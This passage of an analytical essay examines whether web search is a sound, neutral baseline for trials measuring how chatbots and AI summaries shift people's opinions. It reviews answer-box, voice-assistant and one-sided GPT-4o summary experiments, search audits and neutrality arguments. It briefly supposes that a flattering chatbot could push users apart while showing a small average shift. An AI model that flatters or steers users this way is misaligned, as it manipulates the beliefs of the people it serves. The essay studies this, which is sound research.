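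The first experiment added an answer box calling one candidate "the better candidate" to a ranking that favoured the same person. Manipulation power was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.34). On an 11-point scale of voting preference, the average shift was slightly smaller with the box (1.89 points against 1.96). The box did reduce the number of results people opened, from 4.25 to 3.35.

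In the second experiment, the links alternated between pages favouring each candidate, so only the box was biased. Manipulation power among the 119 people who saw a box was 38.6%, or about 19 percentage points if the candidates started with equal support. The shift on the 11-point scale was 0.89 points, less than half the shift in the first experiment. Participants' ratings of the candidates' trustworthiness and likeability did not shift significantly towards the favoured candidate. Participants may have followed the box's recommendation without learning much about either candidate.

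The third experiment replaced the results page with a simulation of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Its 1,138 participants chose one, four or six questions from a list of ten about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the rivals in Australia's 2019 election, and heard an answer to each. For instance, the assistant said one candidate wanted closer ties with the United States while the other wanted more trade with Russia and China. The researchers swapped the names for half the people who heard biased answers, so the candidates' real merits could not explain the result.

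| What people saw or heard | Manipulation power |
|---|---|
| Biased links, no answer box | 44.1% |
| Biased links and a box with the same bias | 48.7% |
| Balanced links and a biased box | 38.6% |
| One biased spoken answer | 43.8% |
| Four biased spoken answers | 59.5% |
| Six biased spoken answers | 65.8% |

When the second answer favoured the other candidate, manipulation power was almost unchanged with four questions (59.2%) but fell to 50.0% with six. The bias was also much harder to notice. With six questions, 40.7% of people reported bias when every answer favoured the same candidate, compared with 7.1% when the second answer favoured the other one.

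As with the ranking experiments, the effects would probably be smaller in most real elections, because participants rated their familiarity with Morrison and Shorten at only 1.14 and 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 10. Swapping the names also meant many answers must have been false for one group, which participants could not have known. The experiment still gives reason for caution about tools that give a single answer, because people have nothing to compare that answer with.

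The box's measured influence again depended on the baseline. A biased box had a large effect when the links were balanced, but hardly any additional effect when they already favoured the same candidate.

### Experiments with model-written summaries

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page contained four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. About four-fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary added no information, because it drew only on the headlines and extracts already on the page.

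On a six-point scale, attitudes were 0.38 points more favourable after a benefits summary than with no summary (*d* = 0.25) and 0.40 points less favourable after a harms summary (*d* = 0.27). Harms summaries also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, whereas benefits summaries had no statistically significant effect on either. Harms summaries were 0.26 points more influential at the top of the page than in the middle. For benefits summaries, the difference was 0.15 points and could be due to chance.

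A *d* of about 0.25 is close to the 0.26 that Epstein and colleagues found for voting preference when a biased answer box appeared above balanced links. The match may be a coincidence, since one experiment compared separate groups and the other compared the same people before and after. But both experiments suggest that a one-sided answer can influence people even when the results below it are balanced.

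Xu and colleagues deliberately made their summaries one-sided, so the experiment does not show how much Google's own overviews influence people. Participants also could not click the links. In real searches, some people would open pages that contradicted the summary, though Agarwal and Sen's results suggest most would not open any page.

*From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which ordinary featured snippets also shifted attitudes. For some topics, the paper's own experiment on search pages and AI-generated podcasts reused search results from the ranking study by Draws and colleagues but added an AI overview. Its "search" condition therefore included text from a language model, unlike the one in the original study.

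### Why a large influence can look small

If people in the search group also read a model's answer, the difference between the groups can be small even when the model has a large influence. Suppose a chatbot moves opinion by M points relative to no research, and a list of links moves it by L points. Let *q* be the share of the search group who rely on an AI summary instead of the links, and assume for now that the summary influences them as much as the chatbot would. The search group then moves by

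(1 − *q*) × L + *q* × M,

and the difference between the chatbot and search is

(1 − *q*) × (M − L).

The next table uses invented effects on a 100-point scale, with the chatbot moving people 8 points and links alone moving them 2. The last column uses the sample-size formula from the four-group trial, again with a standard deviation of 20.

| Share of search group relying on a summary | Shift with search | Shift with chatbot | Difference | People needed per group |
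|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 8 | 6 | 175 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 3 | 698 |
| 90% | 7.4 | 8 | 0.6 | 17,445 |

Compared with no research, the chatbot's effect is 8 points in every row, and 99 people per group would be enough to detect it. A trial with 200 people per group would probably detect the difference between the chatbot and web search in the first row, but would almost certainly miss it in the last.

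A summary is usually shorter than a conversation and may have less influence. If it moved people by 5 points instead of 8, and half the search group relied on it, the difference between the groups would be 4.5 points. If the summary instead moved people 4 points in the opposite direction from the chatbot, the search group's average shift would be −1 point and the difference would be 9 points, more than the original 6. Adding AI to the search group therefore shrinks the difference only if the summary moves people further in the chatbot's direction than the links do.

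The value of *q* is hard to guess from how often overviews appear. Someone who runs three informational queries, each with a 53% chance of an overview, has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one if the chances are independent. Queries on the same topic tend to be alike, so the true figure may be lower. People who see an overview also may not read it or believe it.

### Three ways to specify the search group

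Researchers can give the search group a list of links without AI features, let people search as they normally would, or show everyone the same saved pages. None of these options is both fully realistic and easy to repeat.

| Version of search | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | People use a live engine and their own queries, but lack the summaries they would often see | Moderate: rankings change, and the method of hiding summaries can fail |
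| Search as people use it today | Highest: people see and do what they normally would | Lowest: rankings, summaries and the design of the page all change |
| Frozen set of pages | Lowest: people cannot find anything outside the set, and often cannot choose the query | Highest: another team can show the same pages years later |

A results page with only links is the best baseline for measuring what a language model adds to web pages. One way to get this from Google is to add "udm=14" to the address of the results page, which forces a plain web-only mode. Agarwal and Sen's extension removes the AI overviews less conspicuously. Removing them did not change how satisfied people were with their searches, so a links-only page may feel more natural than one would expect.

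However, an extension that hides AI overviews can stop working without warning when Google changes its code. Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues tracked 1,100 people for seven days in a field experiment with three versions of Google: without AI features, unchanged, and with all searches redirected to AI Mode. On the first day, their extension hid 90% of the overviews in the group without AI features. Google then changed the overviews' code and the success rate fell to zero, according to Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*. Across the whole experiment, the extension hid only 51.1% of overviews.

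Lazuk (2026) reports in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* that removing the AI features raised click-through by 8.8 percentage points, while AI Mode reduced it by 18.8 points. The first effect would probably have been larger if the extension that removed the features had kept working. In a trial about beliefs, the same fault would have shown the links-only group ordinary search pages, including AI answers, from halfway through.

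Search as people use it today is the right comparison for estimating what would change if they switched to a chatbot. But about 95% of ChatGPT users also use Google, according to Similarweb data in Southern (2026), *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*. If researchers don't restrict which tools participants use, some of the search group may also use a chatbot.

A search baseline that includes AI answers also depends on when, where and in what language people search. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) note in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* that Google kept revising its rules for showing overviews during their study. In the audit of Google and Baidu, only 3.4% of all the sites shown in Google's Chinese or English overviews appeared in both. The overlap between Baidu's Chinese overviews and Google's English ones was 0.8%.

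Forcing everyone to use AI Mode does not make a search group more natural. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, many more people dropped out of the AI Mode group than the others, and some installed other extensions to get the plain links back. In the seven-day experiment, AI Mode increased the share of people using rival search engines by 11.2 percentage points. Comparing only those who stayed would leave out many of the people who disliked AI Mode most.

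A frozen set of pages avoids these problems, and researchers can check every page for accuracy, slant and signs that a model wrote it. They can also save an AI summary and randomly assign who sees it, as Xu and colleagues did, to measure the summary's effect separately. The main disadvantage is that frozen pages remove much of what makes search influential in practice. If everyone gets the same results, how people word their searches cannot lead them to one-sided pages or into a data void.

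A large trial could include both links-only search and today's search, with its AI answers, alongside the chatbot and no-research groups. The difference between the two search groups would show the effect of the AI features, and the links-only group would make the results easier to compare with older studies.

### What a study should record

Whichever version they choose, researchers need to know what people actually saw. They should record at least the following:

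- the exact wording and time of each query, along with the search engine, country, language, device and any setting that removes AI features
- a copy of each results page, including the text, position and cited sources of any AI summary
- the pages people opened, how long they spent on them, and whether they expanded a summary or switched to AI Mode
- any chatbot or other search engine that people used during the task
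- how often the intended version of search appeared on each day, and how many people in each group dropped out or bypassed it

Much of this requires software on the participant's computer. *SearchLog* (2026) presents a browser extension for capturing search logs in laboratory studies. Researchers can't rely on reconstructing the pages afterwards, since Google may answer the same query differently a few weeks later. Google's reports to website owners can't replace these logs either, because they don't list individual queries or separate AI Overviews from AI Mode.

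Clicks alone don't show what influenced someone. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* that people may find a satisfactory answer on the results page without clicking, or click and find nothing useful. Someone who never clicked may therefore have taken a new belief from the AI summary. Researchers could roughly estimate *q* by asking participants which part of the page they relied on. Participants may not remember accurately, so randomly hiding the summary from some of them would be a better test of its influence.

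## Whether search can be a neutral reference point

Even a complete record of what searchers saw cannot show that search is a neutral baseline. A trial can measure a difference from any baseline, neutral or not. Neutrality matters when people use the result to judge a chatbot, for instance by concluding that it is harmless because it moves opinions no further than Google does. That conclusion assumes that search doesn't push people in any particular direction, or pushes them only in directions that nobody should object to.

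A search engine could be neutral in at least four senses. The company might not intend to favour a side, or the results might divide space between the sides equally, in proportion to the evidence, or by relevance to the query. The table applies each sense to a settled fact, a live empirical dispute and a question of value.

| Meaning of neutral | Did the Holocaust happen? | Is fracking safe? | Should more people be vegetarian? |
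|---|---|---|---|
| No intent to favour a side | Allows denial at the top if an algorithm put it there | Allows any lean that nobody planned | Allows any lean that nobody planned |
| Equal space | Gives deniers half the page | Possible once someone defines the sides, but can still move opinion | Possible, with many ways to define the sides |
| Space in proportion to the evidence | Works well | Requires a judgement that experts dispute | Fails, because evidence alone cannot answer the question |
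| Relevance alone | Ranks denial highly | Depends on which kind of relevance counts most | Depends on which kind of relevance counts most |

### What good intentions leave open

In December 2016, Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a page from the neo-Nazi group Stormfront that gave ten supposed reasons why it didn't. As Phillips-Brown recounts in *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023), Google denied endorsing such pages and said its algorithms had ranked them using hundreds of factors. That may well be true, and it illustrates the problem with defining neutrality by intent, since a ranking can put a falsehood first even when nobody at the company wants it there.

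Epstein and Li guess that programmers and executives take an interest in only a tiny share of open-ended queries, so that algorithms without human guidance produce most of the opinion shifts that search causes. If they are right, search shifts opinions on many questions that no one at the search company is trying to influence. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, but outsiders can rarely observe it, and an experimenter can infer little from it about what the search group will end up believing.

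### Equal space, and who counts the sides

Checking whether each side gets equal space is much easier than checking intent. But equal space is plainly the wrong standard for the question of whether the Holocaust happened, and for other questions someone must first decide what the sides are.

Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and draws lots to be fair. The draw cannot give equal chances to both the candidates and the parties. If every candidate has the same chance, the interview goes to a Republican two times in three. If both parties have the same chance, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican only one in eight.

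A results page on vegetarianism has the same problem. It could divide its space equally between "yes" and "no", or between considerations such as animal welfare, health, climate, cost, taste and tradition. If the first four mostly favour eating less meat, an equal split by consideration gives that side about two-thirds of the space, while an equal split by answer gives it half.

Epstein and Li regard every useful ranking as biased. They think an equal-time rule would make search results worthless, except perhaps when applied to political candidates.

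### When balanced results still move opinion

Epstein and Li's experiments include a good test of giving both sides equal space. Each experiment had groups that saw biased rankings and a control group whose results alternated between the two sides. The table shows how far each group moved on the scale from −5 to 5.

| Topic (positive side) | Ranking for the positive side | Alternating results | Ranking for the negative side |
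|---|---|---|---|
| Fracking (helpful) | +0.70 | −0.73 | −1.76 |
| Artificial intelligence (useful) | +0.37 | −0.28 | −1.60 |
| Sexual orientation (people are born gay) | +1.02 | +0.15 | −0.86 |

When search results alternated between supporting and opposing fracking, average opinion on it fell from −0.24 to −0.97. These balanced results moved people against fracking about as far as the pro-fracking ranking moved people in favour of it.

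The drift could be chance. Epstein and Li tested whether the three groups differed from one another, but they reported no test of the change within the control group. A rough test is possible from the published figures. The group had about 108 people, and the standard deviation of their answers was 2.7 before the search and 3.7 after it. The standard error of the average change is

SE = √[(2.7² + 3.7² − 2 × *r* × 2.7 × 3.7) / 108],

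where *r* is the correlation between people's answers before and after. The paper does not give *r*, so the next table tries three values.

| Correlation *r* | Standard error | Drift divided by standard error | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 1.66 | 0.10 |
| 0.32 | 0.37 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.66 | 0.27 | 2.72 | 0.008 |

The drift on fracking is significant at the 5% level if *r*, the correlation between people's opinions before and after the search, is above about 0.32. It almost certainly is, because opinions before a search usually predict opinions afterwards quite well. The test statistics for the two biased groups imply a correlation of roughly 0.66, which would put the 95% confidence interval for the drift between about −1.26 and −0.20. Fracking had the largest drift of the three control groups, and looking at three groups gives three chances of a fluke, but multiplying the *p*-value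 by three to allow for this still leaves it at about 0.02. The drifts on the other two topics are too small to distinguish from zero with this test.

The biased groups provide a second check. If the two rankings had equal and opposite effects, averaging the two groups' changes cancels those effects and leaves the change common to both groups. For fracking, the average of +0.70 and −1.76 is −0.53, close to the drift in the control group. For artificial intelligence, it is −0.62. Both averages are more than three standard errors from zero, by the same rough method. For sexual orientation, the average is only +0.08.

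The shift against fracking was probably real, but its cause is less clear. The control group happened to start with a more favourable view than the other groups, and a return towards the overall average could account for about 0.1 of the 0.73 points. Some of the rest may come from answering the same questions twice, an effect that can't be separated from searching because every group searched. The remainder is probably because these participants found the pages against fracking more convincing. Those pages may have had better evidence or better writing, or they may have suited an audience in which liberals outnumbered conservatives by almost three to one.

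Equal space therefore doesn't guarantee an equal effect. A search engine could force the average shift to zero by choosing weaker pages for whichever side would otherwise win people over, but hardly anyone would call that fair.

The drift also changes which biased ranking appears more powerful. Compared with people's opinions before the search, the anti-fracking ranking had the larger effect, 1.76 points versus 0.70 for the pro-fracking ranking. The pro-fracking ranking had the larger effect when compared with the control group, 1.43 points versus 1.03. Both comparisons use the same data, and neither baseline is more neutral.

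Opinions in the control group, which saw alternating results, also spread out. Their standard deviation rose by a full point, compared with 0.5 for the pro-fracking ranking and 0.1 for the anti-fracking one. The standard deviation would not have changed if everyone had moved by the same amount, so some people must have moved much further than others, and some probably moved in the opposite direction. We would expect this if each person picked out the side they preferred from a balanced list.

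### Evidence and relevance as standards

Giving space in proportion to the evidence solves the Holocaust case. Phillips-Brown uses the term "relevance–truth engine" for a search engine that aims for truth as well as relevance, and notes that Google later stopped ranking the Stormfront page because its content was false. But on fracking, someone has to weigh risks to groundwater against other effects, and the experts who could do this disagree. Counting web pages or studies would avoid this judgement but favour whichever side publishes more.

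A search engine can't give each side of the debate over vegetarianism space in proportion to the evidence, because research can estimate how much meat production warms the climate but not how much an animal's life counts against a person's enjoyment of a meal. The engine could follow public opinion instead, but a minority view would then get little space however good its arguments were.

Search companies usually appeal to relevance as a neutral standard. When members of the US Congress accused Google of political bias in 2018, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called providing the most relevant information the company's "true north". Phillips-Brown argues that even a perfectly sincere company could not be neutral by ranking pages by relevance, because pages can be relevant in different ways and there is no formula for how much each should count. A page can be relevant to "hurricane" because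 it explains how hurricanes form, because it covers a storm that many people talk about, or because it contains a lot of information.

Suppose one page scores 9 out of 10 for explaining the topic and 3 for popularity, while another scores 5 and 8. If explanation counts for 70% of the total and popularity for 30%, the first page wins by 7.2 to 5.9. If explanation counts for 40% and popularity for 60%, the second wins by 6.8 to 5.4. The engineers must choose these percentages, and the concept of relevance does not determine them.

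Phillips-Brown accepts that a searcher's purpose is sometimes specific enough to settle the weights, but points out that it isn't always. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton said he did it because that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed at all, but Sutton explained why he chose banks. Different pages would be relevant to each question. But a child who types "hurricanes" out of curiosity has no purpose that would settle the weights.

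Participants in trials are usually in the child's position, since researchers give them a topic to find out about. The argument therefore applies especially strongly to a search group. It assumes that some pairs of pages have no correct order of relevance, which some philosophers reject. But even if a correct order existed, nobody would know it, and the engineers would still have to choose how to rank the pages.

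Ranking by relevance alone creates a different problem when the facts are settled. A page that denies the Holocaust is relevant to the question of whether it happened, so an engine that ranked only by relevance would not demote the page for being false. Google had to add a second value, truth, to get a better result.

### Whether anyone should want neutral search

In 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically exclude some kinds of site and give prominence to others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They thought this betrayed the ideals that had led people to support the web, and they doubted that competition between search engines would correct it. Phillips-Brown explains one mechanism they identified, which is that early engines ranked a page highly if many others linked to it, and so overestimated the relevance of dominant voices and underestimated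 that of minorities.

Others deny that neutrality is a sensible demand. In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2011), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann identifies eight meanings of the term and concludes that none works. Treating all websites equally makes no sense, he argues, because people use search engines to tell websites apart. Relevance is too vague for a regulator to enforce, and requiring engines to return only "good" results would take the choice away from users. He also warns that spammers would benefit if the law forced Google to publish a uniform algorithm.

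These objections concern what the law should require, and several of the eight principles protect websites more than searchers. One of them, according to the full list on the blog The Technium, is that search engines shouldn't cut off sites that depend on their traffic. A researcher choosing a baseline doesn't need to force Google to do anything, but still faces Grimmelmann's main difficulty, because there is no agreed definition of neutrality against which to check the results.

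The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics*, by Herman Tavani and Michael Zimmer, covers two further defences of search engines. Tobias Blanke argues that criticising them for bias is a mistake, because nobody designed them to be neutral or complete. Tavani and Zimmer answer that this begs the question unless neutral search is impossible in principle. Eric Goldman, another legal scholar, regards bias as an unavoidable and even desirable result of editorial judgement. He expects personalised results to reduce the harms of bias, because a query would have several top results instead of one. Tavani and Zimmer find it paradoxical to remedy a lack of objectivity with more subjectivity, and worry about how personalisation would affect democracy.

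Phillips-Brown draws a more useful distinction, between values that override relevance and values that supplement it. A value such as profit or party loyalty overrides relevance if it pushes a less relevant page above a more relevant one, and a company can avoid that. But when relevance doesn't settle the order of two pages, some other value has to. Critics can then reasonably object only to which value the company chose, because it had to choose one.

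In *Speech Engines*, Grimmelmann adds that search engines are advisers that help people reach their own goals, rather than passive conduits or editors. If so, a trial of chatbots against search compares a new kind of adviser with an older one. That is a sound comparison, but the older adviser is unlikely to have zero influence.

### What audits of real rankings found

In a search audit, researchers send the same queries to a search engine many times and record the results. Two audits covering the 2024 US presidential election seem to contradict each other about Google.

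Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025), in *Search engines in polarized media environment*, collected 305,901 results from Google and Bing between June and November 2024. Roughly half of the news sources leaned left, and between 15% and 35% leaned right. Of the ten most frequent outlets, only Fox News leaned right. By contrast, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, found that Google favoured Republicans. They searched for phrases such as "most important issues US elections 2024" and recorded which issues the headlines and web addresses mentioned. On Google, 83% of the mentions were of issues that mattered more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, which was important to almost everyone, the figure was 62%. The other search engines were much more balanced.

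Both findings can be true. An article about immigration on a left-leaning news site adds to the leftward slant if researchers count sources, and to the Republican slant if they count issues. Damião and colleagues acknowledge that many of the mentions they counted may have come from left-leaning outlets or been critical. Without a further measure of the articles' content, neither audit shows which way reading them would move a voter.

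Results also depend on the standard of comparison. For example, in an audit of the 2024 European Parliament election, Damião and colleagues ran neutral queries from five countries and counted how often Google's results mentioned each political family. They compared each family's share of mentions with three possible standards.

| Standard | Google's extra mentions of the radical right |
|---|---|
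| Opinion polls | +30 percentage points |
| Results of the 2019 election | +32 percentage points |
| Coverage in popular news media | +17 percentage points |

All three standards indicate a slant in the same direction, but it looks almost twice as large when measured against polls as against news coverage. Much of the gap between Google's results and voters' preferences apparently arose before Google ranked anything, because the media in most of these countries already gave the radical right more attention than its support would predict. The shares cover only results that mentioned a party, and many mentioned none.

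ChatGPT, which had no web access in this audit, also mentioned the radical right more than polls or past results would predict, though not more than the news did. The pattern is tentative because the audit included only 128 chatbot answers about the European election, but it illustrates how a search engine and a chatbot can share a slant, perhaps because both depend on the same journalism.

Other audits mostly found smaller slants. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) compared Google's news results with a large news database and found that Google's results leaned slightly further left. Right-leaning outlets tended to rank lower in the United States, but Britain showed no significant pattern. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025) reports no consistent ranking bias for queries about LGBTIQ+ topics, but some for queries about particular people.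 *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found that both the choice of engine and the political lean of the query affected the slant of the sources. Judging by the reported statistics, the engine accounted for only about 1% of the variation and the query for about 0.5%.

The query mattered more in the election audit. On Bing, the predicted share of left-leaning news sources was 61.2% for queries about Democratic candidates and 52.5% for queries about Republican ones. In Google's news block, a set of headlines above the ordinary results, the odds of a right-leaning source were around three times as high for Republican queries as for neutral ones. The news block was also erratic. On 3 November, left-leaning sources were 13.5 percentage points more common for Democratic queries than for Republican ones. On 4 November, the day before the election, they were 17.8 points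 less common. In a trial that ran on both days, the search group would have seen quite different sources from one day to the next.

Evidence on personalisation is mixed. For *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018) ran the same political searches in a normal and a private window on the computers of 187 Americans. The two sets of results differed relatively little. The differences were 19.3% larger for people logged in to Google but did not vary overall with party affiliation. This is fairly reassuring for trials within one country. It is also consistent with the later election audit, in which moving between US states changed the slant by only a few points.

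Larger differences appear between countries. For *Digital Gatekeeping*, Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025) used automated browsers posing as users in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York to query three search engines. Results on the Israel–Palestine conflict varied with location and browsing history more than results on everyday topics did, and they did not portray the conflict neutrally. Even Google and DuckDuckGo, which say they don't use browsing history in this way, gave different results to browsers with different histories. A chatbot that gave the same answers everywhere might therefore match search results in one country and differ from them in another.

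### The argument from "no worse than search"

Many people would nevertheless accept an adviser that shifts opinions no more than search does. The argument has three premises:

1. The influence of search on people's opinions is acceptable.
2. The adviser's influence is equal to that of search.
3. What matters about influence is the average shift.

It follows that the adviser's influence is acceptable too. Each premise is plausible for some questions, but the argument works only if all three hold for the same question.

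The first premise does not require search to be neutral. If ranking must always depend partly on some value besides relevance, that value's presence isn't wrong in itself. For a question about prison numbers, search leads most people to sound official figures, and its influence is welcome. Its influence is much less welcome for a new false story that only unreliable sites have covered. The premise therefore has to be defended topic by topic, and people's familiarity with Google does not justify it.

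If an AI adviser and search share a slant, comparing them won't reveal it, so the comparison depends even more on the premise that search is neutral. The British trial by Luettgau and colleagues found a shift towards progressive views with both tools, and the European audit found similar over-mentions in search results and ChatGPT's answers. Neither study shows whether the shared influence was justified, because a match with search can't settle that question.

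Current estimates are too imprecise to support the second premise. The argument needs only that the adviser's influence is no greater than that of search, so a trial would have to rule out only a greater influence. In the British trial, the upper end of the interval for the difference in opinion shift was about 70% of the shift from doing research. Someone willing to accept an excess of up to a fifth therefore could not conclude that the chatbots were within that limit.

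Allowing a tool slightly more influence than the baseline is also a problem if the baseline keeps changing. Suppose regulators accept any tool that shifts people at most 1 point more than the tool it replaces. After five generations, a tool could shift people 5 points more than the first one did, even though every generation passed its test. Search pages with AI answers make this a practical concern, because a chatbot can now pass by matching a page that another language model partly wrote. Including a group that does no research would reveal the accumulated shift.

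The third premise is the weakest. If search moves everybody 1 point left, while an adviser moves half its users 6 points left and the other half 4 points right, both have an average shift of 1 point left. But the adviser has moved the typical person five times as far and has pushed people apart. A flattering chatbot could produce this pattern. The widening spread in the fracking control group suggests that an ordinary search page can do something similar, so researchers should compare the whole distribution of changes for both tools.

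An average also doesn't show whether people move together. Suppose a system's slant varies from issue to issue, with no consistent direction, and typically moves its users by 2 points. If everyone uses the same system, public opinion moves by about 2 points on each issue. If people divide evenly among 25 systems with independent slants, most of the movement cancels out, and public opinion typically moves by 2/√25, or 0.4 points. The effect on each individual is the same in both cases, so a trial that measures individuals on a few issues would miss a difference that could decide a close referendum.

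This objection also applies to search, so it counts less against chatbots in particular and gives another reason to question the first premise. Google already dominates search in most of the world, which makes search one system that influences many people. Replacing it with several competing chatbots could even reduce the danger if their slants were independent, but the slants of models that learned from much the same text may not be.

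### What people would do otherwise

Defenders of the argument have a good reply to most of these objections. People who ask a chatbot about fracking would otherwise have searched Google and seen its slanted results. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the two, and it makes little sense to blame it for influence that people would have been under anyway.

The reply is right for those people. Someone choosing between search and an AI adviser needs to know how the two differ, and a shift that both cause doesn't affect the choice. A precise estimate of zero difference, across the whole distribution as well as on average, would be a good reason not to worry about switching.

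But not everyone who uses a chatbot would otherwise have searched. Let *s* be the share who would have, and suppose that the rest would have done no research. Using A, S and N as before for the average outcomes with the adviser, with search and with no research, the average effect of adopting the adviser is

*s* × (A − S) + (1 − *s*) × (A − N).

If the adviser and search both move opinions by 3 points in the same direction compared with no research, a trial comparing them would find no difference.

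| Share who would otherwise have searched | Average effect of adopting the adviser |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 points |
| 70% | 0.9 points |
| 30% | 2.1 points |
| 0% | 3 points |

Fewer than a third of the British adults in Luettgau and colleagues' survey had recently used internet search to follow politics. This suggests that *s* could be well below 100% for politics, but the figure is not an estimate of *s*. People who turn to chatbots probably search more than average, and many of those who did not search would have watched television rather than done nothing. For questions that hardly anyone worries about, such as how to remove a wine stain, *s* may be close to 100%.

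The reply also assumes that people ask a chatbot the same questions they would have typed into Google, and equally often. If chatting is easier or more pleasant, someone who would have run one search on vegetarianism may have ten conversations about it. A trial that gives both groups one session each would miss any such change in how often people ask.

Finally, the reply addresses whether switching makes things worse, not whether the influence is acceptable. A company that takes over Google's users also gains its power over them, and regulators may reasonably want to limit that power whoever holds it. An adviser that shifts opinions more than search does is also not always worse. If the pages against fracking had the better evidence, an adviser that conveyed it more clearly would move people further than search and leave them better informed. Researchers could check this by testing people's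 knowledge of the facts about fracking. For vegetarianism, they could test only the factual part of the question, and they have no score that would show whether a further shift in people's values was an improvement or a harm.
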